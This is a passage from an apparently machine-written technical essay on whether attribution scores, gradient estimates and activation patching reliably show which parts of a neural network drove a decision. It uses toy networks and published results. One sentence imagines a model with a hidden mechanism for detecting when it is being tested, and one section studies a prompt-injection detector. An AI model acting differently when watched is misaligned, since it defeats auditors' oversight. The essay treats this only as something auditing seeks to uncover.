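# Reliability of attribution methods for auditing neural network decisions

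## Components, scores and interventions in a neural network's decision

Attribution methods score the parts of a neural network, or of its input, by how much each seems to matter to an output. Researchers developed them because a trained network does not come with an explanation of how it works. It is a long sequence of arithmetic steps on millions or billions of learned numbers, none of which is labelled "income" or "kidney failure", for example. People can use the scores to decide which parts to examine first.

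Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant or flags a patient as high-risk, and its developer gives an auditor a ranked list of the internal components with the highest scores for that decision. The auditor has to say whether the decision depended on those components, and so wants the scores to be more than a starting point.

Lists like this already exist in research. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, built one for a model that uses intensive-care patients' discharge notes to predict death outside the hospital within 30 days. They worried that such models rely on note templates, section headers and other documentation habits unrelated to illness. So they trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's internal activity in terms of 8,192 candidate concepts, only 64 of them active on any one piece of text. A language model then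 described each concept from the ten passages that activated it most strongly. Each concept gets a signed score for each patient, and the top-ranked concepts, with matching diagnosis codes, form an "evidence trail" for clinicians to review next to the risk score. Averaged over the notes in which it was active, a concept labelled "palliative care" scored +0.18, towards predicting death, and one labelled "ambulate independently" scored −0.29, away from it.

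That is medically sensible, though Mu and Chen call the system research-stage and do not propose to deploy it. A sensible label does not show whether the prediction would have changed without the concept, which is what the auditor needs to know.

The auditor's question belongs on the top rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply to the study of language models in *Position*. The bottom rung holds associations, such as a component tending to be active when the model gives a particular answer. The middle rung holds interventions, which measure how much changing the component shifts the output on average over a set of prompts. The top rung holds counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether changing the component would have changed the output for this input. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher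 one, and Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability research often makes this mistake. Where a ranked list of scores sits on the ladder depends on how the scores were computed, so the auditor has to know what they consist of.

### The parts of a transformer

The networks behind today's AI assistants are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Researchers call the vector at each token position, as it changes from layer to layer, the residual stream.

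Two kinds of component add to this stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over other tokens (only the earlier ones, in a model that generates text) and outputs a mixture of their information in proportion to those weights. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Heads, MLP layers and neurons all count as components here because an experimenter can score or alter any of them separately.

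Neither heads nor MLP layers overwrite the stream. Each adds its output to whatever is already there, and researchers say that the component "writes" to the stream, by which they mean only this addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write out the consequence. If $h_0$ is the vector with which a token starts, then after $L$ layers

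$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in layer $k$. The final vector is a bill with an item for every component. What makes the bill treacherous is that each component computes its item from the stream as it stands at that point. Change what an early head writes, and every later component that takes in the stream gets a different input and may write something else.

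After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

An auditor rarely needs all fifty thousand or so logits, because the decision usually depends on two of them, such as those for "approve" and "deny". The decision margin is the logit of the chosen answer minus the logit of its main alternative, so the decision flips when the margin falls below zero. Under the softmax, a margin of 2 makes the chosen answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the alternative. For a yes-or-no classifier with a single output, the output minus the decision threshold serves as the margin.

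The margin inherits the additive form of the stream. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) shows the calculation for attention heads. Each possible answer has its own vector in the unembedding, so one can subtract the rival's vector from the chosen answer's and get a direction $d$ along which the margin grows. If head $i$ writes the vector $v_i$ at the final position, its score is the inner product

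$$s_i = \langle v_i, d\rangle,$$

the part of its output that lies along the margin. A positive score pushes towards the chosen answer and a negative one towards the rival. A head may write a very large vector and still score zero, if all of it points at right angles to $d$.

Just before the unembedding, the model rescales the whole stream to a standard size by a factor that depends on all the components together. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) fixes this factor at its value in the original run so that the scores add up. The scores therefore describe that run, and the factor would have been slightly different in a run with a component missing.

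### Inputs and components

The scores described so far are for internal components, but many of the best-known attribution methods score parts of the input, such as the words of a discharge note, the pixels of a scan or the income field on a credit application. SHAP, for example, uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features, and saliency maps colour each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it.

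The two kinds of score are useful for different questions. A refused applicant may want to know whether her postcode counted against her, which is a question about inputs. Someone who suspects that a model has a hidden mechanism for detecting when it is being tested needs to find that mechanism, and a heat map over the prompt is of limited help. Barez and colleagues argue that input attribution can indicate which features matter for a prediction, but not how the network processes them. They add that different input methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some of these methods are insensitive to the network's own parameters. Mu and Chen moved from words to internal concepts partly for reasons like these.

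Moving inside the network has a price. "Income" means something to everybody, whereas "head 7 in layer 12" means nothing until somebody has worked out what the head does. On the other hand, interventions on components are cleaner in one respect. To remove a word from a note, an experimenter must invent a different note, possibly one that no doctor would write. To remove a component, the experimenter leaves the note alone and changes the machinery. (The machinery may then end up in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use, so the problem of unnatural cases does not disappear entirely.)

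### Contribution, slope and the effect of an intervention

For a given decision, a component's contribution score, also called direct logit attribution, is the amount the component writes directly into the margin, as in the formula for $s_i$. Its slope, or gradient, is the rate at which the margin changes when the component's output changes very slightly. The effect of an intervention is the difference between the margin in the original run and the margin in a second run where the component has been altered.

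Only the last of these requires changing anything. An auditor can read contributions off a single run. Slopes also require a backward pass through the network, but one pass gives the slopes for all components, which is useful when there are thousands to score. A slope is a rate, and a ranking needs amounts, so auditors usually multiply the slope by the component's actual output, giving "gradient times activation". Mu and Chen's concept scores have this form. Geometrically, the method takes the slope at the network's current state and extends it as a straight line to the point where the component's output is zero.

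Interventions come in two main forms. Ablation removes a component by replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input (the choice among these can change the result). Activation patching replaces the component's output with the value that it had on a contrasting input and reruns the network. McGrath and colleagues worked with factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". A contrasting prompt might name a basketball player instead. If the output of one head on the basketball prompt, dropped into the baseball run, cuts the margin for "baseball", then that head carried some of the information that told the two athletes apart. Barez and colleagues define the effect as

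$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $x$ is the input, $f$ the network, $S$ the component or set of components, $\tilde h_S$ the replacement value, and $M$ a measure of the output, for which the decision margin will do.

The effect of an intervention also depends on whether the rest of the network can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the output caused by what the component itself writes, with all other components held as they were. The total effect is the change in the output when every later component can respond. McGrath and colleagues point out that the contribution score corresponds to the direct effect when the scaling factor is fixed. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. An auditor who uses a contribution score to predict the effect of ablation is therefore assuming that the later components will not respond,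 or that their responses will cancel out.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the same gap in reward models, the networks that score answers while a chatbot is in training. A reward model outputs a single number, so there is no need to choose a rival answer for comparison, and the score splits exactly into one term per component. Nadaf warns that even then, a component's contribution and the effect of ablating it are different quantities and can disagree. The paper's software library returns them as two separate types of result.

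### A network with two components

A toy network is enough to see how the disagreement arises. It has an early component A and a later component B. On the input in question A writes 3 into the margin. B writes $\max(0,\, 2 - A)$, so it makes up whatever A leaves short of 2, and it writes nothing when A supplies 2 or more. Everything else in the network amounts to a constant −1. The margin is therefore

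$$m = A + B - 1 = 3 + 0 - 1 = 2,$$

and the chosen answer wins comfortably. These are the scores:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution score | 3 | 0 |
| Slope of the margin | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 3 | 0 |
| Fall in the margin when removed alone | 1 | 0 |

The slope for A is 1 because B stays at zero when A moves slightly away from 3, so the margin changes one for one with A. The slope for B is also 1, since any output from B would be added directly to the margin. But B's output is zero, so its gradient times activation is zero too. Ranking the components by contribution score or by gradient times activation puts A at the top and B at the bottom.

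An auditor with that list might reason as follows. The margin is 2, A accounts for 3 of it, and without A the margin would be −1. The decision depended on A. Running the network gives a different answer:

| Run | A writes | B writes | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 3 | 0 | 2 | stands |
| A removed | 0 | 2 | 1 | stands |
| B removed | 3 | 0 | 2 | stands |
| A and B removed | 0 | 0 | −1 | flips |

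When A is removed, B writes 2 and the decision does not change. The auditor's margin of −1 is correct for a different intervention, which removes A but holds B at its original value of 0 to isolate A's direct effect. In this network, that intervention is numerically the same as removing both components.

Turning A down gradually, instead of switching it off, shows where the estimate goes wrong. As A falls from 3 to 2, the margin falls by the same amount, from 2 to 1, as the slope predicts. Below 2, B compensates exactly for each further decrease in A, so the margin stays at 1. Gradient times activation applies the initial slope over the whole distance from 3 to 0, so it gives a fall of 3 when the true fall is 1.

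A's contribution score is still correct, because A did supply everything that carried the decision on that run. The mistake is to infer that the decision would have changed without A. Similarly, the mains supply all of a hospital's power while its backup generator is idle, but the lights would stay on if the mains failed. Neither A nor B is necessary on its own, since removing just one doesn't flip the decision, but the pair is necessary because removing both does. The falls from the two single removals add up to 1, while removing both together gives a fall of 3.

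The experiment can also run in the opposite direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes putting corrupted values into a clean run, which tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, from putting clean values into a corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore one. With both components removed, the margin is −1. Restoring only A's 3 brings the margin back to 2, so A is sufficient to restore the decision, although removing A alone does not reverse it.

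The pattern B produces also occurs in trained networks, whose parts nobody designs. McGrath and colleagues expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the contribution scores implied, since removing a layer could also break later layers that rely on it. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, they found that ablation did less damage than the scores implied for most prompts and layers, because the outputs of later layers changed in ways that counteracted it. This effect, called self-repair, is usually partial in real models, as it is in the example with B. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a simpler case in which two components carry out the same function in parallel, so removing either one has a small effect but removing both has a large one. They note that tests that score each component separately assume that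 removing one has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

Researchers who see a small ablation effect cannot always tell which of these explanations applies. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), researchers removed the six highest-scoring heads from a classifier. Performance fell measurably, which they take as evidence that high-scoring components have a causal role. They also suspect that the model compensated for part of the loss, which they attribute to redundancy in a network larger than its task required. The suspicion is reasonable, but removing the top six heads cannot confirm it, because the compensating components, if they exist, may have scores near zero, like B.

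More careful experiments would not be enough to find components like B. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes that neither a positive nor a null result from ablating a single head can be trusted on its own. It calls for a correctly implemented removal, a continuous measure that has not hit its floor or ceiling, and matched controls on fresh data. These are good requirements for real models, but the toy network has no implementation errors, floor or noise, and removing its components one at a time still gives B an effect of exactly zero.

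## Contribution scores and what they leave out

Contribution scores are quick to compute. On a reward model with 8 billion parameters, Nadaf needed about ten seconds to compute every component's contribution for one pair of answers, and about half an hour to patch every component in turn. An auditor with thousands of decisions to check will want to use the faster method, so it matters exactly what the scores measure.

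### Splitting the margin into one term per component

The final vector $h_L$ is the sum of what the components wrote at the last token position. To rescale, or normalise, it before the unembedding, most recent models divide it by its root-mean-square size $\sigma(h_L)$ and multiply each entry by a learned constant. With those constants in a vector $g$, and $d$ as the direction along which the margin grows, the margin is

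$$m = \frac{d \cdot (g \odot h_L)}{\sigma(h_L)},$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The constants can move over to the direction, giving a single vector $w = g \odot d$. An inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products, so

$$m = \frac{1}{\sigma(h_L)}\left[\, w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{i} w\cdot v_{k,i} + w\cdot \text{MLP}_k\Big)\right],$$

where $v_{k,i}$ is the output of head $i$ in layer $k$. This is an exact identity. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,057 terms: one for the starting vector, 1,024 for the heads and 32 for the MLP layers.

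These terms can be split further. An MLP layer's output is the sum of one fixed vector per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, so each neuron can have its own term. A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this second sum to calculate how much each of two sources of input tokens contributes to the next word through each head.

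The trouble with the identity is the division by $\sigma(h_L)$. Suppose an experimenter removes a component with score $s_i$ and holds all the others at their original values. The remaining vector has a new size $\sigma'$, and the margin becomes

$$m' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(m - s_i),$$

when the score alone would predict $m - s_i$. Take a margin of 2 and a component that writes at right angles to $w$, so that its score is zero. If removing it shrinks the stream to 0.8 of its former size, the margin rises to 2.5. The component had a direct effect after all, through the scale.

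*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) freezes $\sigma$ at its original value, as McGrath and colleagues do, and describes the resulting sum as an approximate reconstruction of the output. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* omits normalisation from the formula. Nadaf folds normalisation into the reward model's output vector for analysis, accepting the small inconsistency this introduces.

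This approximation is harmless for an auditor who only wants to know whether the decision flips. The factor $\sigma/\sigma'$ is positive, so $m'$ has the same sign as $m - s_i$. If the other components are held fixed, removing one flips the decision exactly when its contribution is larger than the margin. This guarantee fails if the model adds a constant after normalising or the classifier has a threshold other than zero. The serious omission is how the other components change in response to the removal, since ordinary ablation does not hold them fixed.

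### Indirect routes and erased writes

The unembedding uses only the stream at the final position, so anything a component writes at an earlier position gets a contribution score of exactly zero. In a loan application, one head might combine the applicant's income and debts at the token where the debts appear. If a later head copies the result to the final position, where it pushes the margin towards "deny", the copying head gets the whole score. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, make the general point that influence can only cross between positions through later layers, so contribution scores are least informative about early layers.

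Contribution scores can also miss components near the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) looks for the parts of language models responsible for sign errors in mathematics. The study measured how much each head contributed to the lead of the sign the model wrote over the other sign. In Gemma, Google's family of open models, the late heads had direct contributions of zero, but ablating them on one type of problem changed the lead because they acted through later MLP layers. The study therefore went on to ablate every head, whatever its score.

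Contribution scores can also err by including too much. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a transformer trained for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. The paper compares two ways of selecting the components responsible for particular mathematical operators, contribution and patching. Contribution produced larger sets for every operator, with many components that the behaviour did not need. It also had no natural cut-off, so the researchers used the threshold from their patching method. They concede that another threshold could have given sets of a very different size.

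An unneeded component can get a high score when a later component erases its output. Suppose an early head writes information that middle layers use, adding 4 to the margin, and a later head removes it, adding −4. Erasing the information frees space in the stream, which has to carry everything in a limited number of dimensions. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao et al., 2023) reports such a case in a four-layer language model, where some heads consistently removed the output of earlier heads. The paper describes this as memory management and warns that contribution scores are misleading when it happens.

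In the example, the early head scores +4, possibly the highest score in the list. But removing it leaves the margin unchanged, because the later head then has nothing to cancel and writes 0. If the later head cancels a fraction $\kappa$ of what the early head writes, removing an early head with score $s$ lowers the margin by $(1-\kappa)s$ instead of $s$. With $\kappa = 0.9$ and $s = 4$, the margin falls by 0.4. The scores must still add up to the margin, but neither head's score means much without the other's.

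Erasure differs from the A and B example, where B stays inactive until A is removed. An erasing head is active in the ordinary run and appears in the list with a negative score, close in size to the positive score it cancels. An auditor can look for such pairs, but a negative score of the right size might also come from a head that has detected real evidence for the rival answer. The auditor cannot distinguish these cases from the scores alone. Ablating the early head usually distinguishes them, because an eraser's output disappears along with its target.

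### Contribution against patching in two reward models

Nadaf measured how far the two methods agree on two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has one attention sublayer and one MLP sublayer, for 64 components in total. For a prompt with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, Nadaf patched each component in turn from the dispreferred run into the preferred run and recorded the change in reward. Nadaf then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the components' ranking by size of contribution with their ranking by size of patching effect. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated.

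| Quality dimension | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The rankings by contribution and by patching effect differ too much for an auditor to use one in place of the other. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLP layers had the largest contributions, at 5.60 units of reward for the last, 1.90 for the second-to-last and 0.91 for the third-to-last. Patching these layers had almost no effect. The largest patching effects were at the start of the network, at 30.31 for the first MLP layer, 11.53 for the second and 6.09 for the first attention layer. On the correctness pair, attention layers in the middle of the network had the largest patching effects.

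The contribution lists also hardly varied from one decision to the next. Nadaf computed contributions for 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In both models, the last MLP layer was among the top ten components for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each set. An auditor given such a list for one disputed decision would mostly learn where this kind of model writes its output.

Nadaf concludes that contributions are for exploration and that causal claims need patching. The advice seems right, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they look. Each comes from a single preference pair, as Nadaf acknowledges, so the whole comparison covers only three decisions per model. A few extreme components can also change the result. For ArmoRM on correctness, Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the effects and not just their order, is +0.42. ArmoRM also combines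 19 separate quality scores with weights that depend on the prompt, while Nadaf's contributions use the plain average of the 19 directions, so they only approximate ArmoRM's reward.

A larger problem is that the two methods measure different things. Contributions cover what a component writes at the final token, whereas the patch replaces the component's output along the sequence. In the first MLP layer, this swaps information about one text's words for information about another's. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward gap of 6.4 between preferred and dispreferred answers in the 200 helpfulness pairs. Turning one answer into the other would change the reward only by the gap between them. Unless this pair's gap was far larger than average, much of the 30.31 is probably damage from mixing two texts.

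Nadaf attributes the tiny effects of the late MLP layers to redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate for a missing layer. The last MLP layer is a good place to test this because it leaves so little room for compensation. Every other component has already written to the stream, so none can respond to its removal, and only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it. By the formula for $m'$, normalisation could hide the loss only if the stream shrank in the same proportion as the sum. If the last MLP layer supplied half of the sum, removing it would have to halve the size of the stream, which would be a strange coincidence rather than redundancy.

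Two more ordinary explanations fit better. The first is that 5.60 may be the last MLP layer's contribution to one answer, since Nadaf's software can report either that or the difference between a component's contributions to the two answers. If so, the layer may contribute nearly the same amount to both, and swapping its outputs would change little. The second is that the patch may miss the final token. Preferred and dispreferred answers usually differ in length, and the software copies outputs only along the stretch that the two sequences share. If the final token lies beyond that stretch, the patch does not change the last MLP layer's output at that token. Nothing after that layer moves information between positions, so the effect would be zero regardless of the layer's contribution. This is an inference from Nadaf's description of the procedure, and repeating the patch at the final token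 alone would show whether it is correct.

### Closer agreement elsewhere

Contribution scores seem to match the effects of interventions much more closely when both apply to the same position. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* studies how Pythia-410M, a small open language model, shifts its preference between two answer words as the numbers of two symbols in the prompt change. The researchers sampled 500 sets of attention heads for each of four ways of ordering the symbols. They summed the contributions of the heads in each set and intervened on the whole set at the final position only. The sums correlated with the effects of ablation at 0.841 to 0.923 and with those of patching at 0.755 to 0.884.

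The same researchers write the margin after ablating a set $H$ as

$$m^{\text{abl}} = m - \sum_{i\in H} s_i + \xi_H,$$

where the residual $\xi_H$ is whatever the contributions fail to predict, such as changes in scale and the responses of later components. For A in the earlier example it is 2, the amount that B adds when A is gone. The equation is true by definition, and contributions predict ablation only to the extent that $\xi_H$ is small. The additive form of the stream does not make it small. In Pythia it evidently was small enough for a good correlation over sets of heads, although the researchers caution that this does not guarantee a correct ranking.

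Jantsch and colleagues get close agreement differently, by adding indirect effects to the score. They start with the unembedding vector of the answer token as the target. A component's inner product with that vector is its ordinary contribution. They then work backwards through the layers. Treating each block as roughly linear around the original run, they calculate which direction in its input would lead it to write towards the answer, and add that direction to the target. Earlier components are scored against this updated target, so their scores include both their direct effect on the answer and their effects through later blocks. The procedure takes one forward and one backward pass.

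Jantsch and colleagues tested contribution scores on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Across the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 200 samples, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with activation patching, and the two methods shared fourteen of their top twenty heads. Among the heads that had a real effect under patching, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every sign agreed, but over all the heads the rank correlation was only 0.39. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the difference to about 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order is mostly noise.

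That explanation is fair, but it is less useful to an auditor, who can find out which heads have a real effect only by patching them. The result also does not justify relying on plain contribution scores, which leave out indirect routes. If anything, it suggests that those routes are a large part of what the scores miss. Nor does the result test for redundancy. The method keeps the activity of the original run, so a component like B, which is inactive in that run, stays inactive in the calculation. Patching one head at a time would also miss B.

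Ablating several high-scoring heads at once is a harder test, and the six-head ablation mentioned earlier had only a modest effect. In that experiment, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) used a twelve-layer classifier that detects prompt injections, which are instructions written to make a language model ignore its rules. Their influence score multiplies a head's contribution by two weights for how much the head and its layer shape the stream. Removing the six top heads for correctly detected attacks lowered F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms, from about 0.912 to 0.898. The classifier detected 257 fewer attacks out of roughly ten thousand and correctly cleared 50 more benign prompts. These six heads, even as a group, were therefore not necessary for the great majority of detected attacks.

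Choosing six heads by contribution alone gave a drop of 0.009. For correctly cleared prompts the order was reversed, with a drop of 0.015 for contribution alone and 0.009 for the combined score, so the extra weights do not clearly help. Bouger and colleagues compare their selection rules only with each other. Without a comparison to six randomly chosen heads, it is hard to say how much of the 0.014 drop any six heads would have produced.

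Averaging may also have weakened the test. Among correctly cleared prompts, one head in the last layer has both the highest average score towards "injection", taken over the prompts where it pushes that way, and the highest average score towards "benign", taken over the others. An average over thousands of runs can rank a head first without showing which way it pushed in the case under audit.

### When the direct effect is what one wants

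Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, prefer contribution scores to patching for one of their questions, with good reason. They gave language models a few worked examples with a hidden operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and asked them to solve a new problem. Then they corrupted one example so that it followed a different operator, and the models often adopted that example's rule. Among the answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that the corruption changed from correct to wrong, 81% followed the corrupted rule.

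Other measurements suggested that this happens in two stages. Heads in the early and middle layers bring in the conflicting evidence, and heads in the late layers resolve the conflict badly. To find the late heads, Jiao and colleagues measured how far each head's contribution shifted away from the correct rule when the bad example was present.

They argue that patching would have given false positives. Replacing an early head's output with its value from the uncorrupted prompt keeps the conflict from reaching the late layers. The answer improves, so the early head looks important for resolving a conflict that it only passed on. The contribution score instead measures only what each head wrote, given the evidence that actually reached it.

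The argument is logically sound, because which heads put the wrong answer into the output is a question about direct effects, and ordinary patching measures total effects. But it isn't backed by a comparison of the heads that each method finds, and it supports using contribution scores only for questions about direct effects. Jiao and colleagues say that contribution does not guarantee causal influence, so they also ablated the late heads. On Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of their four models, removing five of these heads improved performance on corrupted prompts by 10.33% in relative terms. On the other three models, removing five, eight or ten heads produced gains of 0.93% to 4.34%, and in four of these nine tests the gain was smaller than the margin of error. Removing random heads made performance worse every time, which counts in the method's favour.

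In a further experiment on Qwen3-4B, the late heads' contributions shifted much less towards the corrupted rule after the earlier heads were ablated than after random ablations. The contribution scores had shown where the corrupted rule entered the output, but part of the cause lay in the earlier heads.

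## Gradient scores as estimates of patching effects

Gradient scores estimate a component's total effect on the margin, which is the same quantity that activation patching measures. The gradient includes the component's indirect effects through later components because the backward pass runs from the margin back through every later layer. Contribution scores leave these indirect effects out. Gradient scores are good estimates only where the margin changes roughly linearly as the component's output moves from its original value to its replacement.

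### From a slope to an estimated patch

Let $M(a)$ be the margin as a function of one component's output $a$, with the prompt fixed and every later component free to react. A patch replaces $a$ with $a' = a + \delta$, and its true effect is

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a),$$

which is negative when the patch lowers the margin. Taylor's theorem expands the patched margin around the original run:

$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \dots$$

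Here $\nabla M(a)$ is the slope at the original output, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps the linear term and drops the rest:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

If the replacement value is zero, then $\delta = -a$ and the estimated fall in the margin is $\nabla M(a)\cdot a$, or gradient times activation. Mu and Chen's concept scores have this form, so they estimate the effect of zero ablation. A different replacement value gives a different $\delta$, and so a different score for the same component on the same decision.

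Exact patching needs one run of the network per component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 billion neuron outputs, counting each neuron separately at each token, so patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, to get $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass to get the slopes, regardless of the number of components.

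Attribution patching works only if the output measure has a nonzero slope before any patch. Some researchers measure the effect of a patch by the KL divergence, which is zero when the patched model gives the same probabilities as the original and positive otherwise. Before any patch, the KL divergence is at its minimum, where every slope is zero, so attribution patching would give every part of the network a score of zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point this out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and use measures such as a logit difference instead. The decision margin also avoids the problem.

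### A saturated output and integrated gradients

A flat spot can also lie inside the network. Suppose that two components each supply evidence for a decision, and that the output levels off once there is enough of it:

$$f(a,b) = \min(1,\; a+b), \qquad a = b = 1.$$

The two components' evidence adds up to 2, but the output needs only 1. A small change in either component doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are 0. In the earlier toy network, B wrote nothing until A was removed. Here both components are active in the ordinary run, and a gradient score still ranks them last.

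Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. For a function $f$ of several inputs, an actual input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

In the example, with zero as the baseline, $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1. The output has a slope of 1 with respect to each until they reach 0.5, and then it is flat. The average slope with respect to each is 0.5, so each score is also 0.5.

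| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the original run | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in the output when ablated alone | 0 | 0 |

Ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the decision flips at 0.5, at least one of the two must remain intact to preserve it, but neither is necessary on its own.

The two integrated-gradient scores add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between the output at the actual input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it holds for any smooth enough $f$. By the chain rule, the rate at which $f$ changes along the path is the sum over the inputs of each slope times that input's speed, and integrating both sides gives

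$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the whole difference, but it does not determine how the credit is divided. If the path raises $a$ before $b$, $a$ gets a score of 1 and $b$ gets 0. The straight path treats the two alike, so each gets 0.5. Removing $a$ leaves the output unchanged, so the 0.5 does not mean that removing it would halve the output. Completeness also does not carry over to a list of components from successive layers. When an early head acts through a later one, both get credit for the same effect, so the scores can add up to more than the difference.

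Papers on patching use "integrated gradients" for two different calculations. One moves everything together, as above. The other moves a single component from its original value to its replacement and leaves the rest of the input alone. Completeness then makes the score equal to the exact effect of patching that component, provided the path has enough steps. For $a$ in the example, with $b$ staying at 1, that score is 0. An auditor who reads "integrated gradients" on a report therefore needs to know which calculation was used, because only the first gives redundant components credit.

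### How closely the estimates match exact patches

Early evidence suggested that attribution scores estimate patching effects poorly. Syed and colleagues scored edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input, in a small model that completes Python documentation strings. Across the edges, the attribution scores explained little of the variation in the exact patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they conclude that attribution patching overestimated the effects by about a factor of two.

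The slope alone does not support that conclusion. An $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of about 0.52, and scatter alone would produce a slope of 0.52 between two sets of numbers with that correlation and the same spread. Syed and colleagues have better evidence for a few outlying edges. As they gradually moved the output of one of these edges from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose and then its curve bent downward, so the initial slope overestimated the effect of the full patch. Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking edges by these rough scores was better than a slower search with exact patches at recovering the connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

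Agreement was much better in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared language models with recordings of human brain activity on a pattern-completion task (AAABAAA is followed by B). They needed to know which attention heads mattered for the answer in 17 models, so they first checked gradient scores against exact patching on the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of effects was .983, and the two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads and 45 of their top 50, but the rank correlation over all heads was only .60.

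These figures are compatible because most effects are negligible and the order of those effects is mostly noise, which is the reason Jantsch and colleagues gave for the heads they studied. Suppose that 20 heads have an effect of 0.1, that the other 5,100 have effects scattered around zero with a typical size of 0.001, and that every estimate is off by about 0.001. The error is then about 1% of each large effect but as big as a typical small one. If the small effects and the errors follow bell curves, the Pearson correlation is about .99, because the 20 large effects dominate it, while the rank correlation is only about .69, because it mostly reflects the thousands of negligible effects.

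The .60 matters little to an auditor who reads only the top of the list. It matters more if the auditor wants to use the bottom of the list to rule out a component, for instance to state that a head that responds to a protected attribute played no part in the decision. Pinier and colleagues warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable and that a check on one model does not establish accuracy on the others.

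The accuracy of gradient estimates can vary widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) used the same method to compare estimated and exact patching effects in two models that steer robots from camera images and written commands. In GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation between them was 0.946. In π0.5, it was 0.089 and not statistically significant. The estimates may also be less accurate for whole layers than for heads or neurons, because replacing a layer's output moves the model further from the point where the gradient was measured. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, raised this possibility early on, but Kramár and colleagues tested only small components.

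### Effects that a gradient score misses

Falsely high scores are easier to catch than falsely low ones, because the auditor can patch the top few dozen components exactly and discard those that have no effect. Finding a falsely low score requires patching the components that the auditor hoped to skip by using the ranking. Kramár and colleagues looked for the causes of falsely low scores in Pythia, a family of open language models, and found two.

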